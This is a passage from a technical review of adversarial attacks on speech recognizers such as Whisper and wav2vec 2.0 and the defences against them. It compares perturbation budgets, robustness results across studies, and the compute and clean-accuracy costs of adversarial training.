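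Guarantees are much weaker between budgets of different shapes. At the same SNR, the L-infinity box lies inside the L2 ball, so resisting the ball implies resisting the box. But the largest ball that fits inside a box with cap ε has a radius of only ε, while the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre. For a ten-second clip, √n is 400, or 52 dB. A recognizer that withstands the 27 dB box is therefore guaranteed to withstand energy-limited perturbations only at 79 dB and above. Only experiments can show whether it also withstands them at 40 dB. Robustness to perturbations under a masking threshold also has to be tested, since some of them lie outside any useful SNR limit.

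### Robustness at other sizes

Researchers usually report results for several perturbation sizes as a WER-against-SNR curve, running the same attack at a series of limits and plotting the WER at each. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, give the numbers for such a curve, but with amplitude caps instead of SNRs. They scaled 1,000 clips of read English to a peak of 1, then attacked Whisper's base model and a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer with PGD. As a control, they added random noise under the same caps.

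| Cap ε | Peak-relative | Whisper, noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | – | 5.3% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.0001 | −80 dB | 5.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | −60 dB | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | −46 dB | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | −40 dB | 5.6% | 82.1% | 4.4% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | −34 dB | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

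At the smallest perturbation cap, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 both seem almost unaffected. At a cap ten times larger, Whisper's WER is nearly four times that of wav2vec 2.0, so testing at only one cap can miss most of the difference between two models.

A curve of WER against the cap also helps check the attack. WER should approach 100% as the cap grows, because a loud enough perturbation can replace the speech. For wav2vec 2.0, it reaches only 34% at a cap of 0.02, where the PESQ score is 1.6 and the noise is obvious. On a clip with a crest factor of 20 dB, a flat perturbation at that cap has an SNR of 14 dB. Olivier and Raj computed much quieter perturbations, at 25 dB, on a related model, and these gave wav2vec 2.0 recognizers a WER of 80% or more. The low figures in the last column are therefore probably due more to a weak search for perturbations than to a robust recognizer.

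The alternative is to fix the outcome and measure the size. For each clip x, the attacker looks for the quietest perturbation that works and records its SNR, s(x). When success is all or nothing, as with a chosen sentence, this contains the same information as a curve, because

$$\text{share of clips fooled at limit } S = \text{share of clips with } s(x) \ge S.$$

Carlini and Wagner reported their results this way. The method needs no budget in advance, but an untargeted attacker must first decide how many wrong words count as success. An average also hides the spread between clips and cannot include clips on which the attack never works. A median can include these failures by ranking them below every success.

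Olivier and Raj used both methods in their 2022 comparison of seven recognizers, all trained or fine-tuned on read English. They plotted curves for untargeted PGD and ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 100 clips to find small perturbations that worked. Two of the recognizers were encoder-decoders, one built from LSTMs (an older recurrent design) and one from Transformers, which Whisper also uses. They made two more by removing the decoders and reading the encoders' output with CTC.

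| Recognizer | Targeted attacks that succeeded | Mean SNR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM encoder with CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer encoder with CTC | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcripts | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 100% | 32 dB |

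By this measure the LSTMs are much more robust than the Transformers, since the attacker had to add more noise and still failed on some clips. Under PGD, however, the Transformers made fewer errors than the LSTMs. Olivier and Raj found the contradiction hard to explain. The two attacks have different goals, and the targeted attack ran for 5,000 steps while PGD ran for 100, so the experiment cannot separate a real difference between the networks from a difference in how well each search works.

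Changing the norm mattered far less than changing the attack. The seven recognizers ranked in the same order under L2 and L-infinity limits, except that the Transformer encoder with CTC did relatively better under L-infinity. These were ordinary recognizers, though, and a network trained against one norm might do relatively better under that norm.

Sweeps on trained recognizers are rarer. Nafez and colleagues attacked two Polish recognizers at 17, 22, 27, 32 and 37 dB and report that TransferBreaker stayed robust across the range. They had trained at 22 dB, so only the 17 dB test allowed louder perturbations than training did, with samples up to 1.8 times as large. They generated the perturbations on the public model and compared the defence with ordinary fine-tuning. The sweep is good evidence that the defence does not depend on one exact volume, but it doesn't show how WER rises with the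 budget when the attacker has the private weights.

Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, went further outside the training budget, although they studied classification, not transcription. Speech foundation models are pretrained networks, such as wav2vec 2.0, that developers reuse for many tasks. For each task, a developer can keep the network fixed and learn only a weighted mixture of its layers' outputs and a simple classifier on top. Because the mixture isn't known in advance, Mousavi and colleagues train every layer so that its output changes little under attack.

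Let $q_\ell(x)$ be the output of layer ℓ, averaged over the clip and rescaled, and let the mixture weights $\alpha_\ell$ be non-negative and sum to 1. A perturbation moves the mixture by

$$r = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,\big(q_\ell(x+\delta) - q_\ell(x)\big), \qquad \|r\|_2 \le \max_\ell \|q_\ell(x+\delta) - q_\ell(x)\|_2.$$

The inequality holds for any mixture, which is why all the layers are constrained, not just the last. The label cannot change while the perturbation r satisfies $\|r\|_2 < m(x)$, where m(x) is the distance from the clean mixture to the classifier's nearest decision boundary.

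Robustness carries over to a new kind of perturbation, whatever its budget, whenever that perturbation also moves the mixture by less than the margin. But training limits this movement only for perturbations that its own search finds within 30 dB. Limiting movement in the layers is not enough either, because a network can do that by making all its outputs alike. When Mousavi and colleagues dropped the penalty that keeps clean outputs close to the original network's, movement under attack shrank further, but accuracy fell by 19 points on clean speech and by 30 points under attack.

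On one task, recognizing the intent of a spoken command, the training methods ranked the same at every limit tested from 24 to 36 dB. This helps a developer choose a method without knowing the attacker's exact budget. The chosen method may still be less accurate at 24 dB than at 30 dB, the limit used in training, because perturbation samples can be twice as large.

### Other shapes at the same size

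Mousavi and colleagues also tested four attacks at a fixed 30 dB. They measured robust accuracy, the share of clips that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, on keyword spotting, command intent recognition, speaker identification and emotion recognition. The first attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size to raise the classifier's loss. The second pushed clips towards the nearest decision boundary, the third moved the layer mixture as far as possible, and the fourth shaped its perturbation to follow the masking threshold. All four had full access to the target, a wav2vec 2.0 Large system that combined the stabilized layers with a classifier trained for wide margins.

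| Attack, all at 30 dB | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean speech) | 92.3% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 64.0% |
| PGD on the classifier's loss | 69.5% | 73.1% | 40.5% | 34.7% |
| Towards the nearest boundary | 68.4% | 68.3% | 42.2% | 32.1% |
| Largest movement of the mixture | 76.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 44.3% |
| Shaped by masking | 79.5% | 86.3% | 53.0% | 45.8% |
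| Correct under all four | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% |

Without the defence, accuracy was between 0.5% and 5.5% under all four attacks, so the training helped against each of them. The training attack maximized the change in the layers' outputs, and the most similar test attack was much weaker than the attacks aimed at the classifier. If Mousavi and colleagues had tested only with that similar attack, they would have overstated accuracy by 8 to 16 points compared with the strongest single attack on each task. Defences therefore need to be tested on a different objective from the one used in training, even when the budget stays the same.

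The masking-shaped attack was the weakest on every task, but this is not evidence that training under an SNR limit protects against attacks hidden by masking. The attack had to meet both the masking target and the 30 dB limit, so it searched a subset of the perturbations open to the other attacks and in principle could not be stronger. The audit leaves out louder hidden perturbations, such as those of Ettenhofer and colleagues, which had about 200 times the energy that a 30 dB limit allows.

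Two attacks in Olivier and Raj's comparison show how much the direction of a perturbation matters. The Kenansville attack deletes the quietest frequency components of a recording until the deleted part reaches a set SNR. Its δ is the negative of the deleted sound, so it lies within the SNR ball, yet it did not raise WER significantly at any SNR above 20 dB. A genetic attack, which varies perturbations at random and keeps the most harmful, raised WER by only 8 to 20 points at 20 dB. Anyone who tested a recognizer with only these attacks could report strong robustness at 20 dB that a test with PGD would disprove.

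Robustness can fail to carry over in the other direction too. Dompteur's lowest setting stopped attacks hidden below the hearing threshold but not slightly louder ones.

### Changes that are not added noise

Every budget so far assumes that the attacker adds something to the recording. The feature-based attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* instead makes a limited change to features that a pretrained network computes from the speech, then rebuilds the audio with a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound. A penalty discourages jitter and high-frequency artifacts.

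A vocoder does not usually reproduce the original waveform sample by sample, even when the result sounds the same. The difference δ between the two recordings can therefore exceed any ordinary SNR limit, as happens when someone delays a tone by one sample. The sounds this attack can produce barely overlap with those that adversarial training usually covers.

The study computed all its attacks on the public Whisper small model and tested them on defended versions of the same model, without using the defended models' weights. Four defences were variants of adversarial training. The figures below are for read English, with WERs averaged over the four defended models.

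| Attack | Undefended model | Mean of four trained defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 9.1% |
| Strongest waveform attack | 78.8% | 33.7% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 69.9% |

On the undefended model, the feature-vocoder attack was slightly weaker than the best waveform attack. Training lowered WER by 45 points under the waveform attack but by only 5.5 under the feature-vocoder attack, leaving a gap of 36.2 points. On Mandarin speech, which the study scored by character errors instead of word errors, the gap was 31.3 points. Four other defences, which process the audio before recognition or compare several models' outputs, also did little against the feature-vocoder attack, with WERs between 57% and 79%.

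Rebuilding the speech does not explain the errors. When the researchers removed only the part of the objective that attacks the recognizer, WER was 6.6%, close to the clean figure. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered audio with a WER of 5.5%, so the words were still intelligible. In paired comparisons, the volunteers also judged 86% of altered clips indistinguishable from the originals, though the group was small and the study gives no false-alarm rate for identical pairs.

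Such different attacks are hard to match. The study discarded any setting whose automatic quality scores fell below 2.5 on a five-point scale, then kept the setting that did the most harm to the public model. This rule did not handicap the waveform attacks, because the strongest of them scored 2.5 on one quality measure, compared with 3.5 for the feature-vocoder attack and 3.7 for clean speech. However, the amplitude cap for PGD was the largest tested, and its quality scores were still well above the minimum, so a louder PGD attack might have done more harm.

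A more serious limit on the comparison is that the waveform attacks were made without access to the defended weights. Access to the private weights more than doubled WER under attack for Nafez and colleagues' Polish Whisper Medium model, so the 9.1% for PGD may greatly understate the errors an attacker with full access could cause. The results still show that training against waveform perturbations gives almost no protection against an attacker who has only the public model and changes speech in another way. Training recognizers on feature-vocoder audio, which the study leaves to future work, would show whether the defence failed because its training did not include these sounds or because recognizers cannot easily learn to resist them.

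Sounds that play before the speech, like those in Liu and colleagues' attack, also fall outside an overlay budget. Suppose someone adds silence to the start of the ten-second example clip and plays a 0.64-second sound there, with every sample at ±0.02. The SNR over the whole clip is 20 dB, but it doesn't indicate how audible the sound is, because the sound plays alone. A budget for such sounds would have to limit their duration, their absolute level or how suspicious they seem.

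*Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes one attack of this kind, a short sound that makes Whisper output nothing. The sound gave a WER of 99.5% on the undefended model, but only about 6%, barely above the clean figure, on the four models adversarially trained against changes to the speech itself. This may not show that robustness carries over to a threat outside the budget, because the sound was optimized for the undefended model's weights, and further training may have moved the weakness without removing it. A fair test would be to optimize a new sound against each defended model.

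### Natural noise

Training on ordinary noise is far simpler than adversarial training but usually cannot replace it. The linear approximation that Nafez and colleagues use to justify base-only training suggests why. If g is the gradient of the loss, an attacker who can change each sample by at most ε can raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Random changes of ±ε to each sample raise or lower the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. If all the entries of g are equally large, the attacker's effect is √n times greater for a clip of n samples, or 400 times greater for ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz.

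Prescott and colleagues' table is consistent with this. Whisper's WER was 6.1% under random noise at the largest cap, but 38.5% under PGD with a twentieth of that amplitude. At any given cap, random noise has 4.8 dB less energy than a flat perturbation, but that is much too small to explain the difference.

The same reasoning predicts that adversarial training should help against noise. Because $\|g\|_2$ is never larger than $\|g\|_1$, a recognizer that changes its output little under the worst-case perturbation also changes it little under random ones. Nafez and colleagues tested this on Polish speech with background babble at 15 dB and with a telephone codec, a compression method that discards much of the signal. The adversarial training included neither.

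| Recognizer | Training | Clean | Babble | Telephone codec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper Medium | Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| | TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| | TransferBreaker | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS | Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| | TransferBreaker | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

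TransferBreaker had the lower WER in five of the six corrupted conditions, despite making more errors on clean speech. The babble had five times the energy that its training budget allowed, so the protection extended to louder sounds as long as nobody had optimized them to cause errors. TransferBreaker was not compared with ordinary fine-tuning on noisy recordings, which might have produced the same gain without adversarial perturbations.

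Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) studied the opposite direction in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*. They trained four kinds of recognizer on 100 hours of read English, each in three versions: one with only the original recordings, one that added copies at slightly different speeds, and one that added speed changes, background noise and reverberation. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 300 clips per model. Each cell below gives the figure without augmentation, then with all three kinds.

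| Recognizer | WER on noisy speech | Successful attacks | Segmental SNR of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 18.5 → 18.3 dB |
| Encoder-decoder, 5,000 word pieces | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88% → 74% | 9.3 → 6.7 dB |
| Encoder-decoder, 1,000 word pieces | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98% → 96% | 19.4 → 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 28.9 → 27.6 dB |

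Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness, but the evidence supports only a modest gain that depends on the model. Attacks on the two encoder-decoders, which learned most from the augmentation, needed about 3 dB more noise, and on one of them the success rate fell by 14 points. On the Transformer, every attack still succeeded but needed about 1 dB more noise, and on wav2vec 2.0 the augmentation changed almost nothing. Even in the best result, three in four attacks succeeded.

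Training with speed changes alone forced the attacker to add 4.5 dB more noise on wav2vec 2.0, the largest shift in the study by segmental SNR, but training with speed changes, noise and reverberation showed no such effect. Adding noise to the training recipe should not cancel a real gain from speed changes. The shift may come from chance differences between training runs, since each condition was trained only once, which raises doubts about small differences in this experiment.

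Benchmarks that combine natural and adversarial tests make such gaps easier to see. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) has 114 test conditions, including accents, dinner-party recordings, environmental noise, echoes, audio effects and computer-generated speech. The adversarial conditions include perturbations made for a single clip and universal ones that must work on many clips, at SNRs from 10 to 40 dB, the same range as the environmental noise. Shah and colleagues report the rise in WER over clean speech, so that good accuracy on clean speech doesn't hide a lack of robustness. They also normalize scores for how badly each condition degrades the audio. Their printed formula for the single-clip attack has its inequality backwards, requiring the SNR to be at most the limit, so anyone who reimplements it should reverse the inequality.

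Whisper was the most robust recognizer on average, ahead of Canary, a newer model from Nvidia. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had much more training data. However, an average over 114 conditions does not reliably predict performance in any one of them, and Whisper's tolerance of noise does not extend to adversarial perturbations. Shah and colleagues compared models that were already trained, so their results cannot show how training under a particular budget would affect performance in the other 113 conditions, but their collection could be used to test this.

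### Crossing every training budget with every attack

None of these studies trains recognizers under several budgets and attacks each under all the others. That design would answer the question directly. A developer would train one model per budget from the same public weights and recordings: an L-infinity cap, an energy limit, a masking threshold with no separate SNR limit, simulated rooms, and feature-vocoder changes. Two more models, one fine-tuned normally and one trained on ordinary noise and echoes, would serve as controls. The developer would then attack every model under every budget.

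Let $W_{ij}$ be the WER of the model trained under budget i and attacked under budget j, and let $W_{0j}$ be the WER of the normally fine-tuned model under the same attack. The share of the protection that carries over is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{W_{0j} - W_{ij}}{W_{0j} - W_{jj}}.$$

Suppose a masking attack gives the normal model a WER of 100%, a model trained against masking 50%, and a model trained under an SNR limit 70%. Then C is 30/50, or 0.6. A value of 1 means training under i lowers the WER as much as training under j, and a negative value means it raises the WER. The feature-vocoder study gives a numerator of 5.5 points but no denominator, since it has no model trained on its own kind of audio. The ratio is unreliable when training under j hardly lowers the WER, so a report should also give the WERs.

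The budgets need comparable sizes, because a loud masking budget and a quiet SNR budget would differ in strength as well as in shape. One way is to set each training budget so that all the models have the same WER on clean speech, which compares the robustness gained for the same loss of accuracy. Another is to use listening tests to find sizes that people notice equally often. Each cell of the matrix should show a curve over several attack sizes.

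Each attack has to use the weights of the model it is attacking and account for any defence in front of it. Prescott and colleagues showed the effect of ignoring a defence when they passed recordings through neural codecs, networks that compress speech into a limited set of codes and rebuild it. Against PGD perturbations capped at 0.001 and computed without the codec, three codecs cut Whisper's WER from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%. Moderate compression settings looked best, but that advantage largely disappeared when the attack also followed gradients through an approximation of the codec.

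The evaluation should include some attacks that match no training budget, such as a sound added before the speech, because real attackers may also find something that no developer trained for. Three training runs per budget, or 21 for the seven models, would give some idea of chance variation. For a developer who cannot predict the attacker, the figure to compare is the worst-case WER, which is each clip's highest WER over all the attacks, averaged over clips. Mousavi and colleagues compute the worst case this way for labels. A model that does well under four budgets but fails under the fifth would score badly, which is appropriate because an attacker can choose the fifth.

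## What each limit costs in training, and how large the training budget should be

Most of the computing time in adversarial training goes to searching for perturbations, because developers repeat the search for every recording in every epoch (one pass through the training data). Applying a limit, even a stored masking threshold, takes almost no time compared with running a large network. The limits differ in how many times the search must run the network to find a harmful perturbation.

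### Counting gradient passes

A gradient pass runs a recording through the network, computes the loss and works back to the gradient. Ordinary training takes one pass per recording. A PGD search with k steps takes k passes to find δ, and training on the perturbed recording takes one more. Nafez and colleagues also train on the clean recording, which brings the total to k + 2 passes.

An attack that averages over m simulated rooms at each step needs m passes per step, because each room gives the network a different sound to process. The total becomes km + 2. A masking penalty leaves it at k + 2, since the thresholds depend only on the clean recording and a developer can compute them once before training. With ten steps and four rooms, the counts are:

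| Training method | Passes to find δ | Passes to update the weights | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One-step attack | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PGD | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| PGD, one random room per step | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| PGD, four rooms per step | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| PGD with a masking penalty | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| PGD with a masking penalty and four rooms per step | 40 | 2 | 42 |

Averaging over four rooms takes 3.5 times as many passes as plain PGD, but a developer can avoid the extra computation. Qin and colleagues draw one new room at each step, which keeps the count at 12 passes but makes each gradient noisier. The tailored attack, in which the attacker knows the room, also takes 12 passes. The developer draws one room per recording, keeps it for all ten steps and draws another in the next epoch. Over four epochs, each recording is paired with four rooms using 48 passes,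 compared with 168 for averaging over four rooms at every step. Since the tailored attack is also the safer threat model, there is little reason to average.

With Qin and colleagues' settings, storing masking thresholds for 30 hours of speech takes about 7 gigabytes. Each second of audio has about 31 windows of 1,025 thresholds, which at 16 bits per value is 64 kilobytes, twice the size of the audio. The stored thresholds no longer apply if training also changes the clean recordings, for instance by speeding them up.

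In the table, masking takes about as much compute as an amplitude cap, but that assumes ten steps are enough. Qin and colleagues used 5,000 steps per clip, most of them to push the perturbation below the masking threshold. Clipping the spectrum after each step, as Schwarzer and colleagues do, avoids this slow penalty stage, but nobody has shown that ten such steps find perturbations useful for training.

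### Measured training times

Nafez and colleagues timed three methods on one consumer graphics card (an RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory), using about 30 hours of Polish speech.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes per recording, by counting | 1 | 12 | 17 on average |
| Whisper Medium, hours per epoch | 0.42 | 2.91 | 5.20 |
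| Relative to ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, hours per epoch | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Relative to ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 7.1 | 12.9 |

TransferBreaker averages 17 passes because half of its perturbations use only the public model's gradient (10 passes) and the other half use both models' gradients (20 passes). This count excludes the forward pass of each clean recording through the frozen public encoder.

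Standard adversarial fine-tuning took about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning on both recognizers, well below the 12 times that the count gives, or 11 without the clean recording. The paper does not explain the difference or time the parts of a training step separately. TransferBreaker took 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial fine-tuning, more than the 1.4 times that the count gives.

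Within a single method, the count predicts training time much better. In one experiment, the researchers trained on both kinds of perturbation for every recording instead of picking one at random. This raised the count from 17 to 33, a factor of 1.94, and lengthened the full run on Whisper Medium from 20.8 to 40.5 hours, a factor of 1.95. WER under attack fell only from 24.2% to 23.8%, a small gain for nearly twice the training time.

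The count is therefore a reasonable way to estimate training time when a developer adds more search to a method already timed. By that rule, averaging over four rooms would raise the time for standard adversarial fine-tuning of Whisper Medium from 2.91 to about 10 hours per epoch, or from 12 to 41 hours for four epochs. A masking search with 5,000 steps would take around 1,200 hours, or 50 days, per epoch. Both estimates are extrapolations, but the second is so large that no plausible correction would make the masking search practical.

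Memory is another limit. Whisper Medium's peak memory use was 17.2 GB for ordinary fine-tuning, 18.9 GB for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 21.7 GB for TransferBreaker, which keeps a second model loaded. Those runs processed four recordings at a time. Running four rooms in parallel would raise that to 16, which would probably not fit on the card, so the rooms would have to run one after another.

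Defences can also be compared by training time. Standard adversarial fine-tuning of Whisper Medium for eight epochs instead of four takes about 23 hours, slightly more than the 21 hours for four epochs of TransferBreaker, but still leaves the model much less robust than TransferBreaker does to attacks generated from the public model. TransferBreaker's advantage against this attacker therefore does not come from using more computation.

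### Cheaper ways to find perturbations

The shortest search takes a single step and brings the total to three passes. Tramèr and colleagues showed a risk of this method on images: the trained networks learned to mask their gradients. *MIXPGD* (2023) compares speech recognizers trained on one-step, multi-step and mixed attacks. Its recognizer had a WER of 28.75% on read English before any attack, so the results are a weak guide to what would happen with Whisper.

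Developers can also compute perturbations in advance and reuse them. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues tested this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022), on a recognizer trained on 960 hours of read English. Computing strong attacks of up to 200 steps during training could have taken months, so they stored the perturbations beforehand and used them to train a denoiser, a small network that cleans the audio before it reaches the recognizer. For comparison, they used standard adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the recognizer itself on fresh seven-step perturbations. In a third version, they fine-tuned the denoiser on fresh perturbations and kept the recognizer's weights frozen.

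The test attacks had full access to the system, including the denoiser. Every defended version also added faint random noise to its input. The table gives WERs against the true transcripts of 100 clips.

| System | Clean | 7 steps, ε = 0.01 | 500 steps, ε = 0.01 | 500 steps, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.8% | 100.6% |
| Random noise only | 4.7% | 65.7% | 101.4% | 101.2% |
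| Denoiser, stored perturbations | 5.0% | 40.6% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Recognizer, fresh perturbations | 4.7% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 102.0% |
| Denoiser, fresh perturbations, recognizer frozen | 5.6% | 10.3% | 25.4% | 82.8% |

Under the seven-step attack, training on stored perturbations looked as good as training the recognizer on fresh ones. Under 500 steps, the denoiser trained on stored perturbations gave almost no protection, while the same kind of denoiser trained on fresh ones did best. An attacker with full access computes new perturbations against the defended system, while the stored ones came from an earlier stage. The result is from 2022 and a small test set, but the gap between 94% and 25% is much too large to be chance.

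Freezing the recognizer and training only the denoiser saves limited computation, because each step of the search for a perturbation still runs both networks forwards and backwards. Joshi and colleagues did expect it to shorten training, since the denoiser is the smaller network and should need fewer epochs.

Storing perturbations makes more sense when the attack does not depend on the weights that training changes. In base-only training, the search uses the frozen public model, starts from δ = 0 and involves no random choices, so it finds the same perturbation for a given recording in every epoch. A developer who stored these perturbations would need 10 passes once and two per epoch, or 18 over four epochs instead of 48. The total compute would then be fairly close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, as long as nothing else alters the recordings between epochs. Storage would reduce TransferBreaker's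 compute by only about 16%, because its mixed perturbations depend on the changing model.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues used this approach with a masking penalty in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026). They trained a speech tokenizer, a network that turns audio into a sequence of codes for a language model to process. For 2,000 recordings, they ran a 500-step search against four fixed representations of speech, including Whisper's encoder, and then fine-tuned the tokenizer to treat the perturbed recordings like the clean ones. The search penalizes energy above the masking threshold, but its only hard limit is a cap on each sample.

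Zhang and colleagues' search takes a million steps in total. Ten-step PGD on 30 hours of speech would take about 860,000 steps over four epochs if the clips averaged five seconds. The step counts are similar, but each of Zhang and colleagues' steps runs several networks. A developer can make long searches practical by using fewer recordings and computing each perturbation once. The attacks are still those of an outsider, however, because the search never uses the tokenizer's gradients.

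None of the recognizers in the studies described here, as opposed to the tokenizer, was trained on adversarial perturbations hidden by masking or optimized for rooms. Dompteur and the dialogue model by Shamsaie and Modarressi were both trained without any search for perturbations. The training costs given above for rooms and masking are therefore estimates, with no measurements from a recognizer to check them against.

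Another way to reduce GPU time is to do the adversarial training once and reuse the result. Full adversarial training repeats the search for every new task. Wang, Wu and Liu (2026), for example, fine-tune a speech foundation model for recognition with an added penalty meant to keep its attention patterns consistent. Mousavi and colleagues instead made the layers of a pretrained network stable before choosing any task. This took 18.9 GPU-hours on the same type of card, plus 0.37 hours for each task, compared with 10.7 hours per task for full adversarial training. The shared approach therefore uses less total GPU time from the second task onwards.

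The shared network also gives weaker protection than full adversarial training. Averaged over the four classification tasks, its accuracy under attack was 50.4%, compared with 63.0% for full adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean speech was slightly higher, at 82.9% compared with 81.6%. These experiments tested classification, not transcription, so the saving might differ for a recognizer, whose decoder would also need training.

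### The price in clean accuracy

In Nafez and colleagues' tests, clean WER averaged 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. It was 3.9 points higher (20.3%) with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 2.5 points higher (18.9%) with TransferBreaker. Users face the higher error rate even if no one attacks the system.

The public models had an average clean WER of 24.5% on the same speech before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered this by 8.1 points. Standard adversarial training loses almost half of that improvement, and TransferBreaker loses about 30%. This comparison is more useful for an organization that fine-tunes a public model to get better transcripts in its own language. Even the adversarially trained models are better than the public models on average.

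The increase in clean WER varies widely between recognizers. On Portuguese, standard adversarial training added 6.6 points with wav2vec 2.0 but only 0.3 points with Whisper Large V3 Turbo. TransferBreaker had lower clean WER than standard adversarial training in 11 of 12 cases. On the nine combinations that include base-only training, clean WER averaged 16.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, 18.9% for base-only training, 19.6% for TransferBreaker and 21.2% for standard adversarial training. This order fits the idea that errors on clean speech rise with the range of perturbations a network must resist.

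A developer can adjust the price through the weight on the altered recordings in the loss, which is λ₁ = 4 by default in TransferBreaker. On Polish, changing it had these effects:

| Weight λ₁ | Whisper Medium, clean | Whisper Medium, attacked | wav2vec 2.0, clean | wav2vec 2.0, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11.5% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 12.0% | 24.2% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| 6 | 13.2% | 24.8% | 17.4% | 24.9% |

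Raising the weight from 4 to 6 worsened recognition of clean speech without adding protection. The figures at λ₁ = 4 are the same as the Polish results in the main comparison, so the researchers seem to have chosen the setting on their test recordings. The differences are too small for this to explain TransferBreaker's large lead over standard training, but it may make the result look about a point better than it should.

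Not all earlier studies show a loss of accuracy. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that adversarial training lowered clean WER by 1.8 points, from 18.3%. WER under attack was 55%, compared with up to 90% for an ordinary model. The perturbed recordings may have helped the way any additional varied data helps a fairly inaccurate recognizer. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on fresh perturbations left clean WER at 4.7%, the same as with random noise alone. That test used only 100 clips, however, so a difference of 0.2 points is about four words.

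Defences that avoid adversarial training can also raise WER on clean speech. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) trained two recognizers with random Gaussian noise, which needs only one pass per recording. Clean WER rose from 4.4% to 5.6% on a Transformer and from 10.9% to 13.2% on DeepSpeech 2. Under seven-step PGD with ε = 0.01, WER fell from 22.6% to 18.1% on the Transformer and from 97.5% to 87.5% on DeepSpeech 2. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.3, six times the RMS of the ten-second example clip, so quieter noise might have raised clean WER less.

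Nafez and colleagues also put two existing audio cleaners in front of an ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper Medium. On Polish, a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, raised clean WER from 9.6% to 23.1% and left WER under attack at 51.8%. A standard speech denoiser kept clean WER at 10.9% but left WER under attack at 64.2%. TransferBreaker had a clean WER of 12.0% and a WER under attack of 24.2%. The cleaners saved the time needed for adversarial training but gave a worse combination of clean and attacked WER than TransferBreaker.

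### Training on louder perturbations than the test allows

The simplest rule is to train on the same budget that the recognizer must withstand. Mousavi and colleagues do this, training and testing at 30 dB. Nafez and colleagues train at 22 dB and test at 27 dB, so their training perturbations can have 1.78 times the amplitude and 3.2 times the energy that the test allows.

They give two reasons for the larger cap in training. Nobody listens to the training recordings, so those perturbations don't need to be hard to hear, as long as the model stays accurate on clean speech. The larger cap also makes up for the weaker search in training, which uses 10 steps, compared with 50 in testing.

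The linear approximation behind base-only training helps judge the second reason. If the harm from a perturbation grows in proportion to ε, a search that finds only a fraction f of the possible harm needs a cap 1/f times as large to compensate. The 5 dB allowance multiplies the cap by 1.78, which corresponds to f = 0.56. It is therefore about right if ten steps find 56% of the increase in loss that a thorough search would find, and too large if they find 90%. A developer can measure this fraction on a few hundred recordings before training.

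Published results differ on how much the number of attack steps matters. Plain PGD with 1,000 steps did no more damage to Nafez and colleagues' Polish Whisper model than their own 50-step attack when both used the public model's gradients. When Joshi and colleagues gave the attacker full access, increasing the steps from seven to 500 raised the fine-tuned recognizer's WER from 40.4% to 68.8%. Developers seem to have more need to compensate for a weak search when training against white-box attackers than against attackers who have only the public model.

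The argument against the looser budget concerns clean accuracy. Let P be the increase in loss per unit of ε. In the same linear approximation, and leaving out the latent penalty, TransferBreaker's objective is

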